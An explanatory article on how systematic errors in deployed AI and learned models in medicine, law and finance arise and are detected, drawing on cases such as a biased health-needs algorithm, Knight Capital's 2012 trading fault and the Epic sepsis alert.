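# Detecting and responding to systematic errors in deployed AI systems in medicine, law and finance

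## What a systematic error is and how it differs from a software bug

A systematic error in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a wrong output that the system repeats for a whole class of cases. For example, a hospital risk model might score every dialysis patient too low, or a legal research tool might misstate the same rule of procedure to every lawyer who asks about it. Chance errors, by contrast, cannot be predicted from the kind of case.

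Many of the AI systems now used in medicine, law and finance are learned models, meaning that their makers fitted their behaviour to past data instead of writing it out as rules. The US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems degrade after installation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40% of the responding judges, lawyers and other judicial staff had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work. Lenders use learned models to estimate who will repay.

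Systematic errors in a learned model often don't come from a faulty line of code. The provider (the organisation that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) then have to decide whether to take the system out of use while someone looks for the cause, or to change it while it keeps running. They have to detect the fault first, and the better choice then depends on what kind of fault it is.

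### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a model scores 1,000 hospital patients for their risk of an infection, and 100 of them turn out to have it. The (invented) results might look like this.

| Risk score | Infected | Not infected | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Middle | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| Low | 10 | 600 | 610 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hospital sends an alert for every high score. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 60 of 150, or 40%. There is a trade-off between the two. If the hospital also sends alerts for middle scores, sensitivity rises to 90%, but positive predictive value falls to 23%, because only 90 of the 390 alerts are for infected patients.

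AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the hospital sets its threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The infected patient scores higher in 66,600 of them and ties in 17,700, so the AUROC is (66,600 + 17,700 / 2) / 90,000, or about 0.84. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

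All three figures are averages, and an average can hide a systematic error. Suppose that 20 of the 100 infected patients are on dialysis, and that all 20 are among the 40 who had no alert because the model scores none of them high. Sensitivity is then zero for dialysis patients and 75% (60 of 80) for everyone else, but the figures in the table stay the same. To find the error, someone has to think of splitting the results by whether patients are on dialysis.

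### Where systematic errors come from

The most familiar source of systematic error is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Guan and colleagues distinguish three forms. The mix of patients may change, as when a hospital applies a model built on elderly people to a younger population. The condition may become more or less common. Or the link between readings and diagnosis may change, because a new clinical guideline assigns a different diagnosis to the same readings. None of these shifts changes the program's code, and O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), an early guide to AI incidents, notes that accuracy is likely to decline even when engineers maintain the code perfectly.

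The table shows how this can go unnoticed. If the infection becomes half as common and nothing else changes, the high band will contain 30 infected patients and 95 uninfected ones. Sensitivity stays at 60% and AUROC at 0.84, but positive predictive value falls from 40% to 24%, so about three in four alerts are false. Guan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a nine-year study of seven kidney-injury models. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, so a hospital monitoring only AUROC would not have noticed that their predicted probabilities were drifting away from the rates at which patients actually developed kidney injury.

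Moving a system to another hospital causes the same trouble as the passing of time. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. Shifts can also be sudden. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) had to be taken out of use during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not handle the change in patients.

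Developers can also train a model to predict the wrong thing. The outcome they care about, such as illness, is often hard to measure, so they choose a proxy target, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as spending on treatment. The proxy may track the outcome well for most people. If it doesn't for some group, the model will err for that group, and fitting the model more closely to the proxy will not correct the error.

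A model may also rely on an incidental feature of its data. For example, a hospital might send its sickest patients to one scanner, which leaves a faint mark on its images. Training picks up any feature that predicts illness, including the mark. At another hospital, where the mark is absent or unrelated to illness, the model's accuracy falls sharply. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists scanner artefacts and embedded image data among the features that models have used in place of the disease. This fault is hard to catch before release because test images from the same hospital carry the same mark.

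In practice, these causes can occur together. The best algorithm in a 2019 skin-lesion competition had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar images, but 58.8% on a set designed to resemble real clinics more closely. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, which reports the figures, mentions both diagnoses absent from the training data and image artefacts. The drop alone does not show how much each contributed.

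Hallucination is another source of error in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model can state something false or unsupported as fact, in the same confident prose as everything else. It builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Legal citations have a regular form (party names, a court, a year), so an invented one can be as likely a continuation as a real one. The process doesn't include looking the case up unless someone adds a search tool or a checker.

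Manrique and colleagues put 1,042 expert-reviewed questions on Colombian law to 15 models without search tools. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The models did much worse on written answers. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's reference answer, none scored above about 0.45. Only about half of the legal norms they cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or one that does not exist. The models that kept most closely to the question tended, if anything, to be less correct, so a lawyer could not have judged whether an answer was correct by how relevant it seemed. Newer models have since overtaken these, and a tool with search would probably have done better. The mistakes were far from random. Average accuracy was 81% in labour law and 71% in procedural and administrative law, and 14 of the 15 models wrongly answered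 a question about a 2024 court ruling that was more recent than their training data.

### The health-needs algorithm

The best-documented case of a wrong proxy target comes from US hospitals in the 2010s. Health systems ran programmes that gave patients with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were expensive, so the health systems bought algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015.

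The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data (diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs), but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor making the usual comparison of predictions with outcomes would have passed the algorithm.

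Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness instead. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Each year, a Black patient generated $1,801 less in costs than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons they give include practical barriers to reaching care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The code worked as designed, but because less money was spent on equally sick Black patients, an accurate forecast of costs ranked them as healthier than they were.

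The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that measures the size of the gap and did not come from a working model. To test what a different target could achieve, they trained new models on the hospital's data, all in the same way and without race. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The group selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for somewhat less of all costs, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

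Human review of a model's output is a common safeguard, but here the doctors corrected very little of the error. Among patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with the same scores.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model's construction unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, and they planned to include the change in a later version of the product.

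### Where the comparison with bugs breaks down

A software bug is a mistake in code or configuration that makes a program depart from what its makers specified, such as the 2012 trading fault at the US firm Knight Capital. Bugs can also produce systematic errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a study of 67 models, Chen (2026) initially graded answers with a script that picked out the first letter it found. The script consistently mis-scored models that wrote long answers, one of them by 26 percentage points. Chen replaced the script and re-graded the stored answers without rerunning the models. An error in a learned model is rarely resolved this easily, because it is harder to detect as well as to repair.

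A tester finds a bug by comparing a program with its specification. For a payroll program, the tax rules determine the right deduction for every salary. No such document gives the right risk score for a patient, and if one did, the hospital could follow it instead of using a model. Developers can specify only a statistical standard, such as an AUROC of at least 0.8 on past cases, and a model can meet that standard while failing a whole class of patients. The health-needs algorithm met its specification, but the specification was wrong, so no test against it could have revealed the error.

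One failing case is enough to prove a software bug. If a payroll program deducts the wrong tax once, it is faulty. But O'Reilly calls wrong results from learned models "expected features of these systems". A model with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40 of every 100 true cases, so one missed patient is not evidence of a further problem. Proving a systematic error requires counting errors across cases. If the same model catches only 6 of 20 infected patients on one ward, where 12 would be normal, someone should investigate, because chance alone would produce a result that bad less than once in a hundred times. Invented legal citations are a partial exception, since a single search of a law library will prove that a case does not exist. But that search doesn't show how often the tool invents cases or for which questions.

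The cause of a systematic error is also harder to locate, though the difficulty can be exaggerated. An engineer can trace a bug to a line of code or a setting, but a learned model's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of fitted numbers, none of which is the mistake by itself. O'Reilly warns that such complexity can make it nearly impossible to understand what went wrong. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues traced the error they studied to the choice of target, which lies outside the model. They could do this because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, as well as the patients' later health records. Outsiders who study commercial systems seldom have all of these.

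Systematic errors and software bugs are not always easy to tell apart. If a laboratory starts reporting a result in new units and nobody tells the model's maintainers, the outcome looks like dataset shift, but it is a configuration mistake and can be fixed by changing the configuration. Investigators should probably rule out such causes first, since they are the easiest to fix.

### Why retraining changes answers that were right

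A programmer who fixes a bug can usually confine the change to one part of the program and rerun the old tests to confirm that the rest still works. Changes to large conventional systems can also have side effects, but in a learned model side effects are normal. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this as "changing anything changes everything" in a 2015 paper on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning.

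All of a model's outputs depend on the same fitted numbers, so a change to one part of the model can alter outputs elsewhere. Suppose a simple model adds up weighted symptoms, with a weight of 3 for fever and 2 for a fast pulse. A patient with only a fever ranks above a patient with only a fast pulse. The developers then add a blood test whose result largely tracks fever, and refit the model. Much of the weight on fever moves to the blood test, and fever's weight drops to 1. If neither patient has had the blood test, the one with the fast pulse now ranks higher, although nobody has learned anything new about either of them.

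*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of update on the records of 78,475 emergency visits. It compared a model that gained laboratory results with one that was only retrained on its old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of visits it rated most likely to end in hospital admission. The model with laboratory results caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, it caught only 4.2%, while the retrained model caught 18.8%. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. These patients were competing for a limited number of flags with tested patients whose scores had risen. The updates were simulated on past records, so no one was harmed, but a hospital that judged the change by its overall results would have gone ahead with it. Setting separate alert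 thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside.

This problem can also occur without new data. Siddappa and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining a clinical model on the same data changed its predictions for individual patients but did not change its AUROC.

A negative flip is a question that the old version of a language model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small, freely available models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points but also introduced new errors. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. In another test,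 a newer model named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, while its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes the mechanism for models that sort items into categories. Training draws boundaries between the categories, an update moves the boundaries slightly, and some items near them end up on the wrong side.

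Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign in the models' behaviour that would show in advance which answers an update will break, and found none that worked for every task and every update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Of the three trials they single out, one brought a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The deployer's remaining option is to keep cases that the old version handled correctly and run the new version on all of them.

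Deployers may face this problem even if they have changed nothing, because providers update models on their own schedule. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked the language model GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

### One model in many institutions

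When separate people make decisions, their mistakes partly cancel out. If three hospitals each independently misjudge one patient in ten, a patient who visits all three has a one in a thousand chance of being misjudged every time. If all three use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is one in ten, because the second and third opinions only repeat the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits the formal version of this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who wrote in 2021 about "algorithmic monoculture", a term borrowed from farming. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies it to courts, arguing that a shared algorithm exposes the legal system to correlated failures even if that algorithm is more accurate than any alternative.

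Buying different models protects institutions from shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and may attract better models for that reason. Whatever the explanation, a second model that tends to repeat the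 first one's errors gives a hospital a less independent check.

Combining models has the same limit. On the Colombian law questions, the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the items, less than the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. Chen found that all 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or selection among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Still, 5.2% is about two and a half times the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, so a deployer who checks only pairs will underestimate the risk that all the models fail together.

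How much harm a shared error does depends on the setting. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%, though some of the people rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each firm had one post to fill. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs were better matched with the employers they preferred, because those the model ranked highly could choose among several offers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis of hiring that monoculture is "not the inevitable disaster its critics fear", and leaves medicine and criminal justice to later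 work. In a job market, extra offers compensate some people for the shared error, but it is hard to see what would compensate a patient whose illness every hospital's model has missed.

One practical advantage of a shared model is that a repair can spread as far as the error did. Researchers found the fault in the health-needs algorithm using one hospital's records. Its manufacturer could then check the finding on 3.7 million patients, and a new target in the next version would reach every health system that used the product.

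## Knight Capital, 2012: an ordinary software fault and the rules for halting trading

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made trades that nobody had asked for over about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The cause was an ordinary bug in software that used no learned model. The case is still a useful starting point because financial regulators have written detailed rules for stopping a faulty trading system, and under some of those rules a machine decides when to stop it.

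The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, published the findings of its investigation in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's system. It split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg, if run, would keep sending child orders even after the parent order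 was complete.

This did no harm as long as nothing switched Power Peg on. But in the summer of 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had formerly activated it. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

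On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. The error was systematic because every flagged order that reached the eighth server went wrong in the same way.

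The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. The trades also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

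### Warnings that stopped nothing

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when some customers' orders for early trading began causing an internal system to send automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named a function that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, which looks like an obvious clue in hindsight, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened either.

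When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitoring screen they relied on sent no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits, so users had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and that morning its reports were inaccurate.

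The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so connecting the limit to the router could have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight already used automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also capped the prices at which SMARS could trade, but the cap did not cover orders for the opening auction that were received before the market opened, and the 212 orders were of that type.

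### The attempted fix

Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. It left its technology team to look for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one of several attempts to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

The SEC does not record the team's reasoning, but the step was probably less foolish than it sounds. When a system fails on the first day of an update, the update is a likely cause, and rolling back to the earlier version is a standard response. The earlier version of SMARS had run for years without this trouble, but only because nothing was using the flag. By 1 August incoming orders carried the flag, and the rollback did not change that. Once the new code was gone, flagged orders activated Power Peg on those seven servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

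Rolling back a learned model can fail for the same reason. If a hospital has changed its data feed to suit a new version of a model, the old version will receive inputs it was not designed to handle.

The episode is good evidence against changing a live system before anyone knows what is wrong with it. It is much weaker evidence against patching in general, because copying the new code to the eighth server would have ended the faulty orders. Disconnecting that server alone would also have worked, but either fix required the team to know which server was at fault. Disconnecting the whole router required no diagnosis, and the mistaken rollback would then have sent no orders to the market. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

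The order also does not give the time of the rollback, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss the rollback caused. The case cannot show how often live fixes go wrong either, because regulators publish orders about the ones that end in disaster, while successful ones usually attract no attention.

### What the US market access rule requires

Knight's failure came after the SEC had made rules against such failures. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give their customers direct access.

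These brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit before those orders reach the market. The controls must also block orders that appear mistaken because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

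Knight had carried out a review and concluded that it met the rule. But it had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which, because of a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised these repairs as too narrow because they were meant to prevent only a repeat of the same problem.

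Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. This was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC's settlement announcement (2013).

The main requirements of Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, are still in force. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed amending the rule as part of a wider overhaul of US share trading. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), describes this change as a conforming amendment, needed because the rule refers to provisions that the SEC wants to abolish. The overhaul was still pending in October, when Lyudvig (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that it could come in early 2027.

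Brokers still fall short of the rule in ways that recall Knight. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which supervises US brokers day to day, reports that examiners have found some firms setting their limits at unreasonable levels and some exempting certain types of order from their price checks. The guidance also distinguishes a hard block, which rejects an order, from a soft block, which holds the order until a member of staff decides whether to release it. A soft block stops fewer good orders by mistake, but it depends on someone making a sound decision under time pressure.

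### Cancelling every order at once

European law is more specific about emergency stops. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the rest.

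ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU financial markets regulator's answer to a firm's question, allows a firm's kill function to be a combination of switches and procedures across separate systems, provided that a single decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders at once. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), trading venues must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for example when the member has a technical fault and cannot cancel them itself, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

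A cancel function would not have been enough to save Knight. It withdraws orders that are still waiting, but it cannot undo completed trades, and a router that is still running will send more orders. Other parts of Regulation 2017/589 are more relevant to Knight's problem. Firms must set limits on an algorithm's orders and positions before putting it into use, and someone designated by senior management must review any significant change to a live system beforehand. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading. The most relevant rule requires firms to cap how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When the strategy reaches the cap, the system must switch off automatically, without anyone having to find the cause first, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

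Firms have had to have a cancel function since January 2018, according to *Article 12 Kill functionality* in the legal database Better Regulation, and the UK kept a copy of the regulation after leaving the EU. Supervisors are still working on how firms apply these rules. They carried out a coordinated review in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, and in February 2026 ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on pre-trade controls, testing and other subjects to make national supervision more consistent. In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found better governance than in 2018 but material weaknesses in testing and oversight, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*.

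### Why automatic halts suit trading better than diagnosis or lending

Automatic halts work in trading partly because a firm can continuously calculate its positions and their value, so damage shows within minutes. Knight could have found the fault without waiting for a loss by comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Errors in diagnostic and lending models take longer to show. A hospital may not learn for days that a model missed an infection, or for years that it missed a cancer. A lender waits months or years to see which borrowers default, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

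A trading firm can also set meaningful limits in advance. If a customer asks for 100 shares, the router should never buy 101, and the firm knows how much capital it can afford to risk. No comparable limit exists for a single risk score, because even a good model is wrong about some patients and borrowers. A hospital could switch a model off when its daily alerts double, but the cause might be a real outbreak, when doctors need the alerts most. A model that steadily overlooks one group of patients, or rejects one group of applicants, would never trigger a limit on total alerts or rejections. Limits set in advance are therefore only partly suited to diagnostic and lending models.

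The remaining condition is a safe fallback, which for a broker is to stop trading. Customers can usually take their orders elsewhere, and the broker loses some business. Stopping still carries some risk, because the firm holds whatever it has already bought and its withdrawal can make it harder for others to trade. The European Commission therefore also requires firms to plan how they will manage open positions and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market. But these risks are small compared with those of a router that buys and sells without limit.

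If a hospital switches off a faulty diagnostic model, it still has to diagnose patients, and doctors working without the model may miss more cases than it did. A lender can stop lending, but then creditworthy applicants go without loans. It can also return to manual assessment or an older scoring method, which may have errors of its own. Whether the fallback is safer depends on how well it performs for the people affected by the fault, and the organisation has to measure that before it has to decide whether to switch the model off.

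Automatic halts can still guard against faults in the conventional software around a model. If laboratory results stop arriving, or a lender's system starts recording incomes a hundred times too high, a simple check can detect the fault at once and hold back the model's outputs. Such a check would not have caught the problem with the health-needs algorithm, because its inputs were correct and its cost forecasts were accurate.

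## The Epic sepsis alert: paused in one hospital, replaced by its maker

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis because nurses were getting too many warnings. As with a trading limit, the volume alone was enough reason to stop, without first finding the cause. The alert was also poor at identifying patients whose doctors did not already suspect sepsis, an older fault that the number of warnings did not reveal. Michigan researchers published evidence of its low accuracy in 2021, and its maker, Epic Systems, released a replacement in 2022. Three years later, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

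### How Epic built the first version

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids help most when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But doctors often cannot be sure that a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

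Epic sells the software in which hospitals keep patients' records, and the Epic Sepsis Model runs inside it. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used the software at the time of the Michigan research, according to the university's account of the work (Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

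The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplied each item in the patient's record by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total to a score from 0 to 100. Epic fitted the weights to pooled data from three health care organisations. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that the model updated each patient's score every 20 minutes. Staff received an alert when the score reached the hospital's chosen threshold. Epic recommended between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

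To fit such a model, developers need records of past patients labelled with whether each had sepsis and, if so, when it began. Epic took the diagnosis from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that the codes are an unreliable record of who was ill because hospitals and departments bill differently. He also objected that the labels recorded when clinicians recognised sepsis, and "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". The model therefore learned to predict a proxy target, the sepsis that doctors would notice, rather than sepsis itself.

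The model's other design fault was using antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. At 12:20 the model takes in the order, and the score crosses the threshold. At 2 p.m. the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that compares the time of the alert with the time the patient met the definition will count this as a warning an hour and 40 minutes ahead, although the doctor was treating the patient before the alert appeared. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

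The program calculated its scores as Epic intended, so neither fault was a software bug. It did fairly well on Epic's own labels, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### What the Michigan researchers found

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis using criteria from two US government health agencies instead of relying on billing codes. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reported an AUROC of 0.63.

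Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalisations. According to NHLBI, the US government's institute for heart, lung and blood research, the model missed 1,709 (67%) of these cases, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients with an alert went on to have sepsis. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

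In a statement published by the trade news site TechTarget, Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold flagged too many patients. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

Epic's complaint about the threshold is weak, because Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range and no choice of threshold could have changed the AUROC. Finding the 183 patients would be a real benefit, but they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases, and the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each one. Epic's point about tuning was better, and its next version depended on tuning.

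Part of the disagreement was over the definition of sepsis. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under Epic's own definition. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study at another hospital that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same version, at the top of Epic's range. A hospital comparing published figures for two sepsis models therefore has to check first that both used the same definition.

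Kamran and colleagues then examined how much of the model's accuracy came from things doctors had already done. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They measured the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
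| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers counted only scores from before that order, the model did no better than guessing.

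The design faults explain only part of this fall. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a hospital stay, when the record contains less information. To measure this effect, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This rough comparison suggests that more than half of the fall came from the difficulty of early prediction and the rest from the reliance of Epic's model on what doctors had done.

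The model therefore erred mainly on patients whom doctors had not yet begun to treat, who are the patients an early warning is meant to help. To find this, the researchers had to split the results by time, which required a record of when each doctor placed each order. Splitting them by age or sex would not have revealed it.

### The pause of April 2020

Michigan had already stopped the alerts when these studies appeared. It did so three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", said Singh, who chaired the hospital committee that oversaw clinical AI (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The committee decided to switch the alerts off. The published accounts credit the nurses with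 noticing the problem and do not mention any automatic monitoring.

Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, to see whether the nurses' impression was right. They applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 35% fewer patients (6,634) but 43% more alerts (1,363 a day). Two weeks after that, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

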